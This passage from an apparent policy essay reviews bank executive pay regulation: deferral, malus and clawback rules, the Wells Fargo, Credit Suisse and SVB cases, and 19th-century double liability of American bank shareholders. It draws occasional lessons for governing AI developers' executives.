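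Britain had already abolished its bonus cap in October 2023, on the same argument. The cap came from a 2013 European Union law, which Britain had opposed as a member, and limited a senior banker's bonus to the size of the salary, or twice the salary if shareholders agreed. *Does the bonus cap work?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, summarises a study of six large British banks. The study found that the cap had shifted pay from bonuses to salaries without reducing the total. It also found some evidence that deferral had raised total pay, as one would expect if bankers want compensation for waiting.

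### Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress ordered similar rules for the United States in 2010, but regulators still have not adopted them. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank, the law that also led to Rule 10D-1, covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. As Davis Polk explains, it requires six regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a material financial loss. Institutions must also disclose their pay arrangements to their regulators. The Federal Reserve, the SEC and four agencies that supervise banks, credit unions and housing finance must write the rule jointly, and Congress gave them until April 2011.

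US regulators proposed rules on deferring bankers' pay in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither proposal. The first would have required institutions with at least $50 billion in assets to defer half of their executive officers' incentive pay for at least three years. The second was stricter for institutions with at least $250 billion, whose senior executives would have waited four years for 60 percent of their annual incentive pay and faced clawback for seven years after receiving it.

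In May 2024, several of the agencies brought back the 2016 text, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation* (2024). One of the alternatives the agencies suggested, described in American Banker's *Regulators propose new rule to curb incentive-based executive pay*, would have required a large institution to cut or recover pay when misconduct caused significant financial or reputational harm. The main text required it only to consider doing so. The alternative would have removed much of the discretion that British banks have.

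The Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, said he first wanted "to understand the problem we're solving". Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, told Congress in September 2024 that the agencies had to issue the rule jointly and that the Federal Reserve was not ready, according to Thomson Reuters. The text could not become a formal proposal without all six agencies.

ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had urged the regulators to finish the rule. The office noted that they had relied on guidance and supervision instead, and that bank supervisors had raised many concerns about incentive pay. *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on a blog for pay consultants and lawyers, reported that the rule moved to the government's long-term agenda later that year. It appears to have stayed there in 2026.

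Requiring six agencies to agree gave each a veto. Congress could avoid the same outcome for AI developers by giving the job to one regulator or writing the deferral period into law.

### How deferral can raise or lower care

Most people would rather have money now than later, so a bank that defers a bonus has to offer a larger one. Suppose a manager discounts deferred pay by 10 percent a year and a rival bank offers her £1 million today. To match that offer, her bank must promise £1.46 million if it pays the bonus in four years, or £1.95 million if it pays in seven.

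*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models what happens when a regulator makes banks defer pay for longer than they would choose. In the model, if a manager's best alternative job would pay well, moderate deferral reliably makes her more careful. If it would pay poorly, the effect depends on how quickly evidence about her work arrives. Very long deferral makes managers less careful in either case.

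A simplified version shows why. A manager chooses a level of care, a, which costs her effort worth c(a). She receives a bonus after T years unless something has gone wrong by then. Let V be the value of the bonus to her today, allowing for the delay and the chance of losing it. Let I(T) be the proportional rise in her chance of collecting it from a little extra care. Because bad loans take time to default, I(T) rises with T. She adds care until the last bit of effort costs as much as it gains her:

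V × I(T) = c′(a)

Here c′(a) is the marginal cost of care. The equation implies that a bank can make her more careful by offering a more valuable bonus or by waiting longer before paying it. If her discount rate exceeds the bank's by r, a bonus worth V to her costs the bank V × e^(rT), so a longer wait also costs the bank more.

If an executive could earn a lot elsewhere, the bank can keep her only by offering a package worth at least that much, plus compensation for her effort. Because the bank must give her this much anyway, it delays her bonus only as long as needed to get the care it wants. The bank wants less care than society does, because depositors, taxpayers or others bear part of the loss if it fails. If a regulator requires a somewhat longer delay, the bank has to compensate her for the extra waiting whatever she does, but it also learns more about her work. Extra care then costs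 the bank only the compensation for her extra effort, so it asks for more care.

If a banker has only poor options elsewhere, the bank pays the bonus only to make her careful, and it can shrink the bonus when the rules change. Without the rules, the bank would choose the delay that makes it least expensive to get her to take care. A longer delay makes each pound of bonus worth less to her, but it also allows more evidence to emerge about how careful she was. Whether the bank then asks for more or less care depends on how much of that evidence emerges in the added years.

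When a bonus is delayed for very long, the extra money needed to compensate the manager for waiting outweighs the benefit of a higher chance of discovering problems. Suppose she values the effort of being careful at £100,000, and carelessness always causes a problem that loses her the bonus if anyone discovers it before she is paid. If there is a 70 percent chance of discovery within four years, a four-year bonus must be worth about £143,000 to her today, so the bank must promise £209,000. If three more years raise the chance to 80 percent, a seven-year bonus needs to be worth only £125,000 today, but the bank must promise £244,000. If the delay is long enough, the bank will decide that her being careful is not worth the bonus it would have to promise.

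This is a better defence of the 2025 reform than competitiveness, since cutting deferral from seven years to four could in principle make bankers more careful. But the model does not establish how many years are too many, and the regulators' own figures suggest that waiting beyond the fourth year would still reveal a good deal. Senior staff at AI developers tend to have excellent outside options, so the model implies that moderate deferral should make them more careful, provided that they can't simply move to a company without it.

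### What experiments and bank data have found

Harris, Mercieca and colleagues at the Bank of England (2018) tested bonus rules in a laboratory experiment, described in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*. Participants chose investments on behalf of a hypothetical bank. Some received a bonus in proportion to the returns, with no penalty for losses. Others had the same kind of bonus with a cap, or with malus after a loss. Both the cap and malus reduced risk-taking compared with the plain proportional bonus.

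The cap also seemed to make participants put less effort into searching for good projects, but malus had no statistically significant effect on effort. This favours malus, because bankers who screen projects less carefully may choose riskier ones.

Both effects shrank considerably when participants had to hit a performance target to earn any bonus. Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a follow-up study with 253 participants, some of whom earned bonuses for beating their peers. These participants took more risk than people paid only for their own results, and malus and the cap did much less to restrain them. They took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss. If AI developers pay their executives for releasing better models than their rivals, malus may restrain them less than it would in a less competitive industry.

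The experiments did not test clawback, so nobody had to return money they had already received. The stakes were also far smaller than a senior banker's bonus. The results are good evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size at a real bank.

In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied the pay code that Britain introduced in 2010. They compared British banks with British companies outside banking, before and after the code. They also used differences between the British, American and EU pay rules, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?*. They measured systemic risk, meaning how much a firm's troubles add to those of the wider financial system and how badly the firm suffers when that system is in trouble.

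Systemic risk rose after 2010 for both groups, but less for the banks, as the regulators had intended. British banks also lost more chief executives who had not been forced out. These executives may have left for jobs with fewer restrictions on pay, which would hurt the banks if the best ones left. The departures could also be harmless, or even useful if the people who most disliked deferred pay also wanted to take the most risk. The study cannot separate these possibilities.

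Some of the difference in risk may come from other changes regulators made to banking after 2008, including to how much capital banks had to hold, because most of those changes did not apply to companies outside banking. Compulsory clawback began only in 2015, so the results probably reflect deferral and malus.

Still, the study is some evidence against the view in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) that no empirical evidence shows that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reports that no study had clearly identified the bonus cap's effect on individual bankers' risk-taking, because the data were too limited.

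Neither the experiments nor the bank data can show whether these rules prevent rare disasters. Suppose each of six large banks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none collapses in ten years is about 55 percent, or 74 percent if pay rules halve each bank's risk. Ten years without a collapse would be likely either way, so a researcher could not tell from them whether the rules had worked. Kleymenova and Tuna avoided this problem by measuring systemic risk instead of counting collapses, but a decision that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe may not change such measures until the catastrophe happens.

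Laboratory participants see the results of their choices within a session and can learn from their losses, but an executive who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will almost always see no disaster and will usually collect the whole deferred bonus.

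## What was taken back after Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

After a scandal or a collapse, someone still has to cancel the executives' pay or collect it from them. Three banks have faced this problem since 2016. At Wells Fargo, the board used its powers under the bank's pay plans. At Credit Suisse, the Swiss government ordered the pay cuts. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the American law on recovering pay did not apply, so a federal agency sued for damages instead.

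### Wells Fargo: $183 million in seven months

For years, employees in Wells Fargo's retail bank opened accounts customers had not asked for, because managers pressed them to meet sales goals that few could reach honestly. A newspaper exposed the practice in Los Angeles in 2013, and the city attorney sued in May 2015. On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo settled with the city and two federal regulators for $185 million. By then the bank had fired about 5,300 employees over the unrequested accounts. John Stumpf was still chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, had just retired.

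Wells Fargo's pay plans let the board cancel bonuses and share awards that had not yet been paid out, without a restatement or a court order, according to the bank's *2017 Proxy Statement* (2017). On September 25, 17 days after the settlement, Stumpf agreed to give up $41 million in unvested shares. The board cancelled $19 million of Tolstedt's. Neither received a bonus for 2016 or any severance pay.

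Tolstedt also held vested options, which let her buy shares at a fixed price and sell them. She agreed not to exercise them until the board had finished investigating, so the board could still take back about $47 million.

The board's lawyers then conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed Tolstedt for resisting scrutiny and playing down the problem, and Stumpf for being too slow to investigate it. The directors decided they had cause to dismiss Tolstedt, which cancelled her options. They also demanded $28 million from Stumpf for shares he had received in March 2016. The table combines the report's figures with those in a later shareholder settlement.

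| Decision | Whose pay | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2016 | Stumpf | $41 million | Unvested share awards |
| September 25, 2016 | Tolstedt | $19 million | Unvested share awards |
| February 21, 2017 | Four retail bank managers | $15.5 million | Bonuses and share awards |
| February 28, 2017 | Eight other senior executives | $32 million | 2016 bonuses and part of their 2014 share awards |
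| April 7, 2017 | Tolstedt | $47.3 million | Vested options she had not exercised |
| April 7, 2017 | Stumpf | $28 million | Shares he had already received |

The total comes to about $183 million. Only Stumpf's $28 million, or 15 percent, was clearly a clawback, and the bank may not have had to collect even that from him. The board's chairman said the bank could "capture" the money from a retirement plan that was due to pay Stumpf in the coming months, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. A company can do this only if it still owes the former executive money.

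The bank could have avoided this clawback by suspending the share payment while it investigated, then cancelling it. When it gave Stumpf the shares in March 2016, the city attorney's lawsuit was already ten months old, and directors had left a meeting the previous October with serious doubts about Tolstedt.

Even after these losses, Stumpf left with stock worth more than $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). The board had therefore taken somewhat less than half of the stock he would otherwise have held.

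### The penalties that regulators added

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced its first cases against individuals in January 2020, more than three years after the settlement. Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking. He also paid the SEC $2.5 million for his part in misleading investors about the bank's sales figures.

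Tolstedt settled with the OCC in 2023, paying $17 million and accepting a similar ban, according to the OCC (2023). She also settled with the SEC, paying a $3 million penalty and repaying about $1.9 million in gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023). She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. A judge sentenced her to three years of probation, including six months confined to her home, and a $100,000 fine, according to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*.

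Pay recoveries and penalties together cost Stumpf and Tolstedt about $89 million each. At least three-quarters of that was pay the board had taken back years before the regulators finished. The OCC (2020) considered these clawbacks when it decided how to settle, so the fines might have been larger without them.

Executives who fought the OCC did better than those who settled early. The agency had ordered two former auditors to pay $8.5 million between them, but in April 2025 it settled for $150,000. It had also fined Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's former risk officer, $10 million and banned her from banking for life. Later in 2025 it dropped the fine and the ban, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The bank's insurance had paid the lawyers for all three.

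Russ Anderson was one of the four managers whose pay the Wells Fargo board had cancelled in February 2017. The cancellation remained in force even though the OCC's much larger penalty did not stand. The OCC collected more than $43 million from former executives over about five years, less than a quarter of what the board took in seven months.

### Credit Suisse: cuts by government order

In March 2023, the Swiss government backed emergency loans to Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, and arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. This support triggered pay cuts because Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act requires the government to impose measures on pay when a bank this important to the economy receives federal aid.

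On March 21, two days after the takeover announcement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council makes decisions on variable remuneration at Credit Suisse* (2023) reported that the finance department was suspending bonuses that Credit Suisse had awarded for years up to 2022 but not yet paid. On April 5, the government told the department to make permanent cuts for the top three levels of management. Executive board members lost all of their outstanding bonuses, managers one level below lost half, and those on the next level lost a quarter.

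The Credit Suisse bonus cuts affected around 1,000 people (Deccan Herald, *Swiss court rules that Credit Suisse bonus cuts were unlawful*). The size of each cut depended on the manager's rank, not on their part in causing the bank's problems. For bonuses already paid, the Swiss government only told the bank to examine whether it could recover them and to report back (Markets Media, *Swiss Government Cuts Credit Suisse Bonuses*, 2023).

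Twelve managers challenged the cuts in a test case and won. On March 31, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the department had no sufficient legal basis for permanently reducing or cancelling the bonuses (*No bonus reductions for former CS Managers*, 2025). The court held that Credit Suisse had guaranteed these bonuses in its employment contracts. The managers therefore had a binding claim to the money, and Swiss law protects such claims as property.

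The government appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, arguing that the lower court had ignored the exceptional circumstances of the takeover, which lawmakers could not have foreseen, according to Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse Bonuses Ruling Challenged by Swiss Government to Top Court*. UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse's obligations, also appealed. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling while it considered both appeals, according to Bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers*, so the twelve managers who had won their case still had to wait for their money.

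Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, the case suggests that malus has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Switzerland already had a law requiring the government to act on pay after a rescue, but the court found it too weak to cancel bonuses that employees had a contractual right to. Wells Fargo's directors could cancel awards because those awards had been subject to cancellation from the start. The British rules on malus similarly require banks to attach the condition before awarding a bonus, so the banker never has an unconditional claim to it.

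The ruling is narrower than some of the headlines about it. It concerns one country's law, and it does not prevent employers from using cancellation clauses in their contracts. The court also objected to permanent cuts, which leaves more room for a temporary freeze. But a government that waited until after an AI disaster to cut executives' bonuses would probably face the same objection wherever courts treat earned pay as property. A government's safest course would be to require, in advance, a cancellation clause that covers the harm it has in mind.

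### Silicon Valley Bank: a lawsuit in place of a clawback

SVB failed on March 10, 2023, after losses on its bonds led depositors to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, took control. Congress appeared to have provided for such a case in Section 210(s) of Dodd-Frank, which lets the FDIC recover up to two years' pay from senior executives and directors substantially responsible for a financial company's failure.

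But section 210(s) applies only when the FDIC uses the Orderly Liquidation Authority, as an article published by the law firm Hirschler explains. Dodd-Frank created that procedure for financial companies whose ordinary bankruptcy could endanger the whole financial system. The FDIC winds up insured banks under an older law, which has no equivalent clawback. Section 210(s) therefore did not apply to SVB, even though it was one of the largest bank failures in American history.

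In January 2025, 22 months after the collapse, the FDIC instead sued SVB's former chief executive, Gregory Becker, its former chief financial officer, Daniel Beck, and more than a dozen other officers and directors. The agency accuses them of negligence and "egregious mismanagement" of the bank's risks, above all the risk that interest rates would rise. In a related case, it alleged that the bank had bought billions of dollars of long-term bonds at low interest rates, sold the hedges that would have limited its losses, and paid a $294 million dividend.

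The FDIC's lawsuit seeks billions in damages, whereas Section 210(s) would have let it recover only the pay each person had earned in two years. But to win damages, the FDIC has to prove that the defendants breached their duties and that this caused the bank's losses. The sum also far exceeds what the defendants could pay themselves, so any large recovery would have to come mainly from insurance.

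In October 2025, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). She found the allegations sufficient for the case to continue but did not rule on whether they were true. The suit was still pending in 2026, more than three years after the bank failed.

The FDIC has had more success against SVB's parent company, whose bankruptcy trust claimed about $1.7 billion from the agency. The FDIC replied that it owed nothing because the parent had helped the bank's officers and directors mismanage the bank. *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled on the officers' liability in February 2026. She held that California law holds officers liable for ordinary negligence, while directors keep the stronger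 protection of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts generally do not second-guess directors' decisions made in good faith and on reasonable information.

After a three-week trial that ended in July, Freeman ruled for the FDIC. She accepted an expert's evidence that the alleged mismanagement had cost the bank at least $4.52 billion on its securities, according to the financial news service Octus. The finding is encouraging for the FDIC's case against the individuals, but they can still contest it before a different judge. Those with claims on the bankrupt parent also bear the $1.7 billion loss, none of which comes out of the executives' pay. PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* reported that the agency was still pursuing Becker and others separately.

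### The bills to extend recovery to failed banks

In March 2023, within weeks of SVB's failure, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Josh Hawley and two colleagues introduced the Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act to close the gap. It would have extended the Dodd-Frank power to any bank that the FDIC takes over, and required the agency to recover some or all of the pay that executives had received in the previous five years. It also provided for investors in a failed bank's parent company to bear the bank's losses.

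The Senate Banking Committee preferred a milder bill, the RECOUP Act, which would have let regulators recover pay and strengthened their powers to fine and ban executives. The committee approved it by 21 votes to 2, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Bipartisan Bill Allowing Failed Bank Executives’ Pay to be Clawed Back*. Warren called it a reasonable compromise, but Hawley thought it "watered down", as National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Takes Up the RECOUP Act* reported. The Warren-Hawley bill had covered more forms of pay and more people, including outside directors and controlling shareholders. The RECOUP Act never became law.

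Warren, Hawley and others tried again in March 2026. Their bill, S. 4050, would require the FDIC to recover pay after the failure of any bank with at least $10 billion in assets, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Bipartisan group of senators re-introduce banker clawback legislation* (2026). It would reach back three years, compared with five in their earlier bill. For a failure like SVB's in March 2023, it would cover pay since March 2020, a year further back than section 210(s) allows.

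The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the day its sponsors introduced it and had gone no further by June, according to *Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act* (2026), from the legislation tracker Congress Docket. A House member had introduced a separate bill on failed banks' executives two days before S. 4050. Three years of bipartisan support had therefore not changed the law, and the FDIC would face the same gap if another bank like SVB failed.

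### Whether cancelling pay is quicker than reclaiming it

Wells Fargo took 17 days to cancel $60 million in unvested shares, but five to seven months to cancel about $95 million in bonuses, share awards and options that the executives had not yet turned into cash. It took seven months to demand the return of $28 million it had already paid. These cases are therefore not strong evidence that cancelling pay is quicker than recovering it. Much of the delay came from working out who was to blame, which a board has to do whether or not it has already paid the money.

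The Swiss government also moved fast, ordering the permanent cuts 17 days after the takeover, but two years later a court found them unlawful. Cancelling a bonus stops the money at once, but if the recipient has a good legal claim, the dispute can last as long as any other lawsuit.

Malus does change who has to wait. At Credit Suisse, the managers had to sue, and their pay remained withheld during the appeals. At SVB, the FDIC has to sue, and the executives keep their pay unless it wins. The SVB case is weaker evidence about speed, because a suit for damages involves harder questions than a clawback would, but it still illustrates how long the process can take when nobody has held back any pay.

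### Whether boards act only under outside pressure

Wells Fargo's directors had reason to act well before they did. Between May and July 2016, a board committee learned that the retail bank had fired 2,770 people for sales violations since the start of 2014. That July, Stumpf announced Tolstedt's retirement and praised her as "a standard-bearer of our culture".

The board began cancelling pay only after the settlement made the scandal national news. Senators wrote to the bank to ask whether it would claw back pay from Tolstedt and Stumpf. On September 20, Stumpf told a Senate hearing that the decision was up to the board, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo CEO says board is considering clawing back* (2016). The board acted five days later. The second round, in April 2017, followed a similar pattern. The directors approved it in about the same week that Institutional Shareholder Services,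 a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against 12 of the board's 15 members.

Shareholders had also sued the bank's officers and directors. In the 2019 settlement, Wells Fargo agreed that the facts alleged in the lawsuit had been a significant factor in $122.5 million of the pay cuts, according to Lieff Cabraser and Saxena White's *Forfeiture and/or Return of Executive Compensation* (2019), which the shareholders' lawyers filed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers in such cases can ask for higher fees if they have won something for the company, and the bank had little to lose by agreeing. The suit cannot explain the first $60 million, because the shareholders filed it four days after the board's decision.

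The directors say they did not know the full number of firings until September 8. Outside pressure arrived the same day, so nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the new information. But the earlier figures were bad enough to justify at least suspending Tolstedt's awards, so pressure better explains the timing.

We can learn little about how boards behave from Credit Suisse and SVB. The Swiss government imposed the pay cuts at Credit Suisse. At SVB, the FDIC had replaced the board, and several former directors are now defendants. When a company collapses, its directors may have lost their authority or be responsible for the failure, so a clawback that only they can enforce may be useless in the worst cases.

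## Double liability of American bank shareholders, 1863 to 1937

From the Civil War to the 1930s, the shareholders of American national banks had double liability. If a bank failed, each shareholder could receive a bill, called an assessment, for up to the par value of their shares. Par value is the nominal value a company assigns to a share when creating it. Someone who held ten bank shares with a par value of $100 each could owe $1,000 on top of the lost investment.

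Shareholders owed this money whenever the bank could not pay its debts, whether or not anyone had misbehaved, so no board had to decide who was to blame. Wells Fargo's board did have to decide that before it cancelled most of its executives' pay.

### From state charters to the National Bank Acts

By 1830, most states had given ordinary companies limited liability, but many made an exception for banks. Pennsylvania introduced double liability in 1808, Massachusetts in 1811 and New York in 1827, according to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021). New York soon dropped the rule, but its 1846 constitutional convention revived it, and Congress used New York's version as its model.

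Depositors could not see how good a bank's loans were, and for most of this period they had no public insurance. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that states adopted double liability as banks came to rely more on deposits and less on issuing their own banknotes. It was also cheap to administer, and 32 of the 39 states that eventually adopted it did so before they had a department to supervise banks.

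The National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864 created banks with federal charters. Senator John Sherman of Ohio proposed the clause that made their shareholders doubly liable. He wanted to discourage owners and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations" and to give creditors a claim on more than the bank's own capital. He predicted that the rule would make creditors' protection "ample beyond all danger", but he left later Congresses to decide how to enforce it.

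Historians disagree about which Act first contained the clause. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021), a study for the OCC, dates it to 1864. But the Senate debate it cites took place on February 9, 1863, about two weeks before the first Act became law, so 1863 seems more likely.

The 1864 Act made shareholders liable "equally and ratably, and not one for another" (quoted in Hendrickson 2014, *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*). Each shareholder was therefore liable only for his own shares. If half of the shareholders were bankrupt, the others did not have to pay what the bankrupt ones owed.

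Double liability less than doubled what shareholders could lose, because the extra liability applied only to the capital they had paid in at par. It did not cover the bank's surplus, which came from past profits and from selling new shares above par. At state banks in the 1920s, paid-in capital made up about half of total equity. The owners of a bank with $100,000 of paid-in capital and $100,000 of surplus could therefore lose $300,000, compared with $200,000 under ordinary limited liability.

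The federal rule applied only to national banks, but it encouraged more states to adopt the same rule for the banks they chartered. By 1930, either 34 or 38 of the 48 states had double liability or something stricter, depending on whether one uses the count in *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* (Salter, Veetil and White, 2017) or *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013). The remaining states kept ordinary limited liability, which later allowed economists to compare the two rules.

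### How a receiver collected the money

When a national bank failed, the Comptroller of the Currency appointed a receiver to sell its assets and pay its creditors. The receiver estimated how far the assets would fall short of the bank's debts. The Comptroller then assessed shareholders for the shortfall, up to the par value of their shares. If the shortfall was 40 percent of the bank's paid-in capital, shareholders owed $40 for each $100 share.

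Winding up a bank could take years, and the first estimate of its losses was sometimes too low. Courts let the Comptroller order further assessments as the losses became clearer, as long as the total did not exceed the par value of the shares. Depositors could therefore receive some money early without giving up their claim to the rest.

Receivers sued shareholders who refused to pay. Because Sherman had left the method of enforcement open, judges had to settle most of the details, and the Supreme Court alone issued more than 50 rulings on the subject. Courts allowed receivers to collect from the estates of shareholders who had died and to charge interest from the date of the assessment, which removed the advantage of delaying.

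Shareholders could not use their deposits at the failed bank to offset what they owed under double liability. Someone with $100 of shares and $100 on deposit had to pay the full $100, then wait with the other depositors for whatever fraction the receiver could pay. Otherwise, shareholders would have recovered their own deposits in full at the other depositors' expense.

### A failed bank with $100,000 of capital

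Suppose a bank has paid-in capital of $100,000, divided into 1,000 shares of $100, and owes its depositors $600,000. It fails, and the receiver sells its assets for $450,000 after expenses. Depositors are still owed $150,000, which is more than the par value of all the shares, so the Comptroller orders the largest assessment the law allows, $100 a share.

If every shareholder paid, the receiver would collect $100,000. Some have gone bankrupt and others have disappeared, so the receiver collects only half.

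| | Amount | Share of the original deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to depositors from the bank's assets | $450,000 | 75 percent |
| Paid to depositors from the assessment | $50,000 | 8 percent |
| Never repaid | $100,000 | 17 percent |

The assessment raises the depositors' recovery from 75 to 83 cents on the dollar, covering a third of what they would otherwise have lost. A solvent shareholder with 50 shares pays $5,000, on top of losing his investment. The receiver cannot charge him more to make up for shareholders who are bankrupt.

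### Shareholders who sold before the failure

A shareholder who expected a bank to fail could try to escape liability by selling the shares to somebody who knew less about the bank or had no money. If this had worked, the best-informed shareholders would never have paid, and depositors would have had claims only on people who could not pay them.

Courts and legislatures closed most of this gap. Anyone who sold shares after a bank had got into trouble remained liable. Some states went further and kept sellers liable for up to a year if the buyer turned out to be insolvent, even if the sale came before the bank failed, so sellers there had a reason to care whether buyers could pay.

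Receivers could also pursue whoever appeared as the owner in the bank's records. A person who had sold months earlier could still owe the assessment if the bank had not recorded the sale, unless he had tried in good faith to report it and the bank had been negligent. This rule was harsh on some honest sellers, but it was meant to let depositors look at the list of shareholders and judge how much those people could pay.

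Some insiders arranged sham sales, in which a friend without money became the owner on paper while the seller kept the real interest. Others held shares through companies or trusts. The Sixth Circuit's *Laurent v. Anderson* (1934) concerned a trust that had taken over the shares of the National Bank of Kentucky and issued certificates in exchange. Banco Kentucky, a holding company, bought 95 percent of the certificates and, after the bank failed, argued that it had never owned any of the bank's shares.

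The court disagreed because Banco received the dividends and could direct how the trust voted, which made it the real owner and liable for the full assessment. But Banco was itself in receivership by then, so the bank's receiver was not guaranteed to get the money. Tufts and Tufts note that in such cases the assessment could pass through to the holding company's own shareholders, which made holding companies less attractive as shields.

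These rules held shareholders liable if they sold shortly before the bank failed, but not if they sold much earlier. A banker who made reckless loans in 1925 and sold his shares to a solvent buyer in 1927 owed nothing when the bank failed in 1930, and the buyer owed the assessment instead. Liability that follows the shares therefore has the same weakness as paying managers in stock, because a manager can sell before the losses from his decisions appear.

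### What the assessments brought in

Tufts and Tufts found that receivers of national banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52 percent. OCC records show that depositors and other unsecured creditors had claims of $942.9 million and received $593.3 million, or 63 cents on the dollar. The money from shareholders made up 16 percent of those payments. Without it, creditors would have received about 53 cents on the dollar, so double liability covered roughly a fifth of what they would otherwise have lost.

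The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller reported a lower total in 1992. They counted $68.4 million recovered between 1865 and 1934, or 28.3 percent of creditors' total losses, according to Mitchener and Richardson. Their total is probably lower because it stops in 1934, when receivers were still working through many of the banks that had failed in the Depression. Hendrickson reports that they also found receivers collected over 50 percent of the assessments, which agrees with the OCC study's 52 percent.

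Macey and Miller's best-known figure, which supporters of double liability often quote, is that depositors lost an average of only 44 cents a year per $1,000 of deposits. This figure can easily mislead. Creditors of failed national banks lost 37 cents on the dollar, so the 44 cents must be an average that includes deposits at banks that never failed. It is low mainly because few national banks failed in most years. Double liability may have been one reason for that, but the figure does not measure how much it contributed.

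Collection varied widely from bank to bank, so a depositor's protection depended heavily on who owned the bank. Receivers collected less than 18 percent of the assessment at a tenth of the banks and more than 85 percent at another tenth. They collected 85 percent overall in Delaware and 75 percent in Massachusetts, but only 25 percent in Nevada and 16 percent in the District of Columbia.

Shareholders with money could expect to pay in full, because a receiver could find and sue them, while those close to bankruptcy had little to fear. A collection rate of about half therefore does not mean that the rule had half its intended effect on behaviour. The rule worked best when the people who controlled a bank were rich, and those who controlled small local banks were often among the richest people in town.

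### Closing a bank while it could still pay

Double liability may have saved depositors more money by encouraging early closures than through the assessments receivers collected from shareholders. Shareholders who feared an assessment had a reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay everyone.

If losses reduce the equity of the bank with $100,000 of paid-in capital to $20,000, its owners can close it and keep the $20,000. Or they can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $60,000 or losing $100,000, which loses $20,000 on average. Under limited liability, the gamble leaves the owners with either $80,000 or nothing, an average of $40,000, so they take it.

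Under double liability, owners who lose the gamble must cover an $80,000 shortfall. They have an even chance of gaining or losing $80,000, so the gamble is worth nothing on average. Closing the bank is worth $20,000, so they close it. If they expect receivers to collect only half of the assessment, the gamble is also worth $20,000. Weak enforcement could therefore undo the rule's effect when it mattered most.

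Owners voluntarily liquidated 5,907 of the 14,394 national banks that the OCC chartered in its first 72 years. Between 1913 and 1928, voluntary liquidations outnumbered forced ones by nearly three to one. Federal law required each national bank director to own shares with a par value of at least $1,000, and many owned far more. The directors knew about their bank's losses and had the power to close it, and as shareholders they would have to pay if they waited too long.

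Still, these counts are weak evidence about the rule's effect, because owners can close a bank for many reasons and nobody knows how many of these banks would otherwise have failed. Salter and colleagues favour reviving extended liability but accept that comparing these closures with those of later decades is inconclusive, because deposit insurance and new regulation reduced closures of both kinds.

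### Why double liability might not reduce risk

Depositors who count on shareholders' money to cover losses may watch the bank less closely, as lenders do when public money protects them. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) models this problem.

A simplified version of their model shows both effects. A bank has 10 of its shareholders' money and 90 of deposits. It lends out all 100 and will owe depositors 95 in a year. Safe loans return 110 with a probability of 95 percent, and risky loans return 114 with a probability of 80 percent. Otherwise, either kind returns nothing. The safe loans are better for society because they return 104.5 on average, compared with 91.2 for the risky ones.

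| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' expected payoff under limited liability | 0.95 × (110 − 95) = 14.25 | 0.80 × (114 − 95) = 15.2 |
| Owners' expected payoff under double liability | 14.25 − 0.05 × 10 = 13.75 | 15.2 − 0.20 × 10 = 13.2 |

Under limited liability, the owners choose the risky loans. Double liability costs them 10 whenever the bank fails, which happens more often with risky loans, so they switch to the safe ones. If safe loans succeed with probability p and risky loans with probability q, and the owners have paid in E, double liability makes safe loans more attractive by (p − q) × E. In this example, that is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5.

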